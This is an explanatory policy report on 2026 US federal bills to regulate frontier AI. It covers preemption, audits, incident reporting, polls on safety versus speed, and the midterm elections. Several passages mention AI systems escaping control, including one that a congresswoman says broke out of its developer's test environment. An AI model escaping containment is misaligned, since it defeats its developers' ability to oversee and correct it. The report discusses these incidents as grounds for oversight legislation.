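| Incidents | Confidential reports, normally within 15 days | Loss of control counts even if nobody is hurt |
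| Enforcement | No government approval before release | Up to $1 million per violation per day, and state attorneys general can sue |
| Whistleblowers | Nothing | Protection for employees and contractors, with double back pay |

Some of these duties are stronger than California's. The draft's definition of a critical incident includes loss of control even when no one is injured, while SB 53 requires an injury. Because the penalty accrues daily, a developer that broke a rule for 30 days could owe $30 million. The draft also authorised $100 million a year for the centre, the same amount that Obernolte later proposed, and then withdrew, for his separate bill on it.

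Three details of the text favour the other side.

The draft's ban on state rules applies to every AI model, but its federal duties apply only to developers that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and that have over $50 million in revenue. A state could regulate how a company sells a small chatbot for children but could not write a rule specifically about how the company trains it, and the draft contains no federal rule that would cover that training.

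If Trump had signed the draft on 1 March 2027, states would have lost their power over AI development that day. Large developers would have had until 1 March 2028 to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor. Both these duties and the ban on state rules would have expired on 1 March 2030, so the main federal rules would have applied for only two of the three years in which states could not regulate development.

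An auditor must judge whether a developer has reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the draft defines as enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If a model is expected to bring $50 billion in benefits and has a one in a hundred chance of causing a trillion-dollar disaster, the expected loss is $10 billion, so on a simple calculation the safeguards pass. The standard therefore allows a more valuable model to carry more risk, which makes the economic argument part of the safety test. The draft doesn't say who estimates the benefits or whether the developer's own profits count.

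The sunsets also conflict somewhat with the promise to build something that lasts. Of the first title's main provisions on frontier AI, only the whistleblower protection has no end date. The end dates could give safety supporters some leverage, because companies that wanted preemption renewed in 2030 would have to return to Congress, and supporters could demand that the duties continue in exchange. But Congress could also renew the preemption without the duties.

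### Objections to the draft

Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* (2026) called the draft "a disastrous proposal that Big Tech is celebrating". The consumer group objected that the federal government had repeatedly failed to pass meaningful AI protections. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, who had welcomed the testing centre's change of name in 2025, told Roll Call that a rule states had written as a floor would become a federal ceiling.

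Carson's objection looks stronger in hindsight. When the draft came out, the federal duties matched or exceeded most of what states required, so barring states from going further would have given up little. By November, after the summer's escapes, California was proposing compulsory testing during training and a cap on AI systems that design their successors. Both proposals regulate development, so the draft would have blocked them until it expired.

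The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported opposition to the draft bill from industry groups as well as from civil society and labour, but described it as the best chance yet for significant federal action.

The Institute for Law & AI wanted Congress to fix the draft before passing it but argued that some law was urgent. It wrote that officials seemed to have been caught by surprise in a recent intervention against one AI company. They had improvised a heavy-handed response with powers never meant for frontier AI, and had given the company no due process. This is a business case for regulation, because a developer may prefer a licensed auditor and a known penalty to a sudden order from Washington.

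### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan reworked the frontier sections for seven weeks and introduced them on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, with the four other members, two from each party, who had joined them in releasing the draft. The rest of the larger package stayed behind. In the version introduced:

- preemption is narrower, and Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) describes a uniform national standard for transparency, auditing and the reporting of catastrophic risk;
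- developers' duties rise in tiers, which depend on how much they spend on AI research and development;
- developers report serious incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days;
- the reports go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security;
- the Commerce Secretary can issue emergency orders to suspend or restrict a developer's activities when a catastrophic risk is imminent.

The section-by-section summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) adds that federal auditors would report every year on whether the private auditors were still independent of the AI industry. The emergency power is the biggest addition because the June draft gave no official a comparable power.

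The narrower preemption won over some critics. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, had concerns about the June draft but called the new bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date, in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. The advocacy group Public Knowledge also backed it. The preemption would still constrain the states, however, because it covers transparency, auditing and incident reporting, which are the subjects of SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

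The sponsors defended the bill with all three frames. Trahan promised to protect the public from catastrophe "without slowing the innovation that keeps America competitive". Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, said that staying ahead of adversaries required both innovation and guardrails, and pointed to an AI system that had broken out of its developer's test environment that week. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called the situation a "four-alarm fire".

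Subramanyam then pushed for a committee vote in September and for new wording on containing AI models, according to Kelley's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows the bill still pending in the Energy and Commerce Committee in September. By the end of that month, the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the elections was a relatively toothless one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

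### Where the bills stood in December 2026

The Great American AI Act remained a draft. Trahan released a revised FRONTIER Act around the beginning of December. Obernolte had not formally joined it, though Trahan said they were still talking. Two stronger proposals appeared in the same week. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three.

| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
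|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Trahan | Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat | Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican |
| Who tests models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Release | Government can block dangerous models | Government must approve a model first | Government can block models that seem unacceptably dangerous |
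| Federal safety standards | None that bind | Licensing conditions | Binding |
| Stronger state laws | Not overridden | Not overridden | Not overridden |

The last row is the largest change since June, when the two parties' best offer to each other centered on preemption. Hashim and colleagues at the AI news outlet Transformer call it a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. The change also removes what the industry and the White House most wanted from a federal law, which may make it harder for the new bills to win Republican votes or Trump's signature. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor, and the other two bills have none.

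The SAFE AI Act would let the testing centre limit how fast a developer's models gain abilities and require a set level of human oversight. It could effectively ban fully automated AI research. But most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider far too slow given the current pace of progress.

The White House's Super Intelligence Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, so developers may have auditors sooner than any of these bills could provide them. However, the next administration could easily drop that demand.

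### Polls on safety and speed

Polls suggest that voters care more about AI rules than about beating China, contrary to what the politicians who led the preemption campaign assumed. In spring 2025 Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that promotes American leadership in technology, surveyed 3,128 American adults. Asked to choose, 80 per cent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly, and 9 per cent wanted it to develop AI as fast as possible even if that meant fewer such rules.

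The result is more convincing because the sponsor would have had every reason to welcome the opposite answer, but the question's wording weakens it. The question combined AI safety with data security, which many people worry about for reasons unrelated to dangerous models. The reference to maintaining rules may have suggested that strong ones already existed, and the question left out who would get ahead if America slowed down.

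In August 2024, the Pew Research Center asked 5,410 adults whether they worried more that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. Fifty-eight per cent said not far enough and 21 per cent said too far. The lead is smaller than in Gallup's survey but still large, and Pew's question did not mention safety or speed.

In a poll Transformer published in December 2026, voters wanted the next president to back an AI slowdown, which goes further than accepting slower progress as a side effect of rules.

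None of these polls tests the central claim of the competitiveness strategy, that the same rule wins more support when its backers talk about growth. A direct test would describe one rule to everyone, such as compulsory audits, and randomly vary whether the argument for it concerned accidents, hostile states or market leadership. The survey experiments in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* come closer, but they found a preference for safety as an aim of AI rules, which does not show which argument would win more support for a particular rule. An argument about growth might still win over people who dislike regulation. It might matter more with the few officials and executives who can block a bill than with the public.

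### The November 2026 midterms

The two largest American AI developers, or people who run them, funded opposing campaign groups. Leading the Future, which the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI president Greg Brockman helped to fund, launched in August 2025 with commitments of more than $100 million. It campaigned for a single national standard instead of a patchwork of state laws. Carson and the former Republican congressman Chris Stewart founded Public First to support candidates who favour AI safeguards. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First's advocacy arm in February 2026.

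Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Transformer's analysis, found that the industry's groups did poorly, that the pro-safety groups did well, and that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

Both findings can be true. In a wave election, most of the winning side's candidates would have won anyway, so a group's record depends heavily on which candidates it picked. The industry's groups failed to make support for AI rules politically damaging. Members of Congress who feared heavy hostile advertising after voting for audits have less reason to fear it now, even if no voters were thinking about frontier models.

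Voters heard more about everyday problems than about catastrophe. *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, by the law firm WilmerHale, described candidates of both parties campaigning on job losses, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills that they blamed on data centres. The firm expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. That may not help the frontier bills, because a Congress that hears most about chatbots and electricity prices could pass laws on those and leave audits of the largest developers for later. The preemption proposals of 2026 also mostly left state laws on children and consumer products alone.

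Transformer considers strong federal legislation much more likely than it was before the 2026 elections. It also expects spending on AI in the 2028 election to far exceed the 2026 total, which would increase the pressure from campaign money.

Some Republicans have started to change their argument. In 2025, competitiveness was the case for a ten-year ban on state AI rules. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas congressman, uses it to argue for some rules, writing in Transformer that his party should answer voters' worries about AI with safeguards that still let America move fast.
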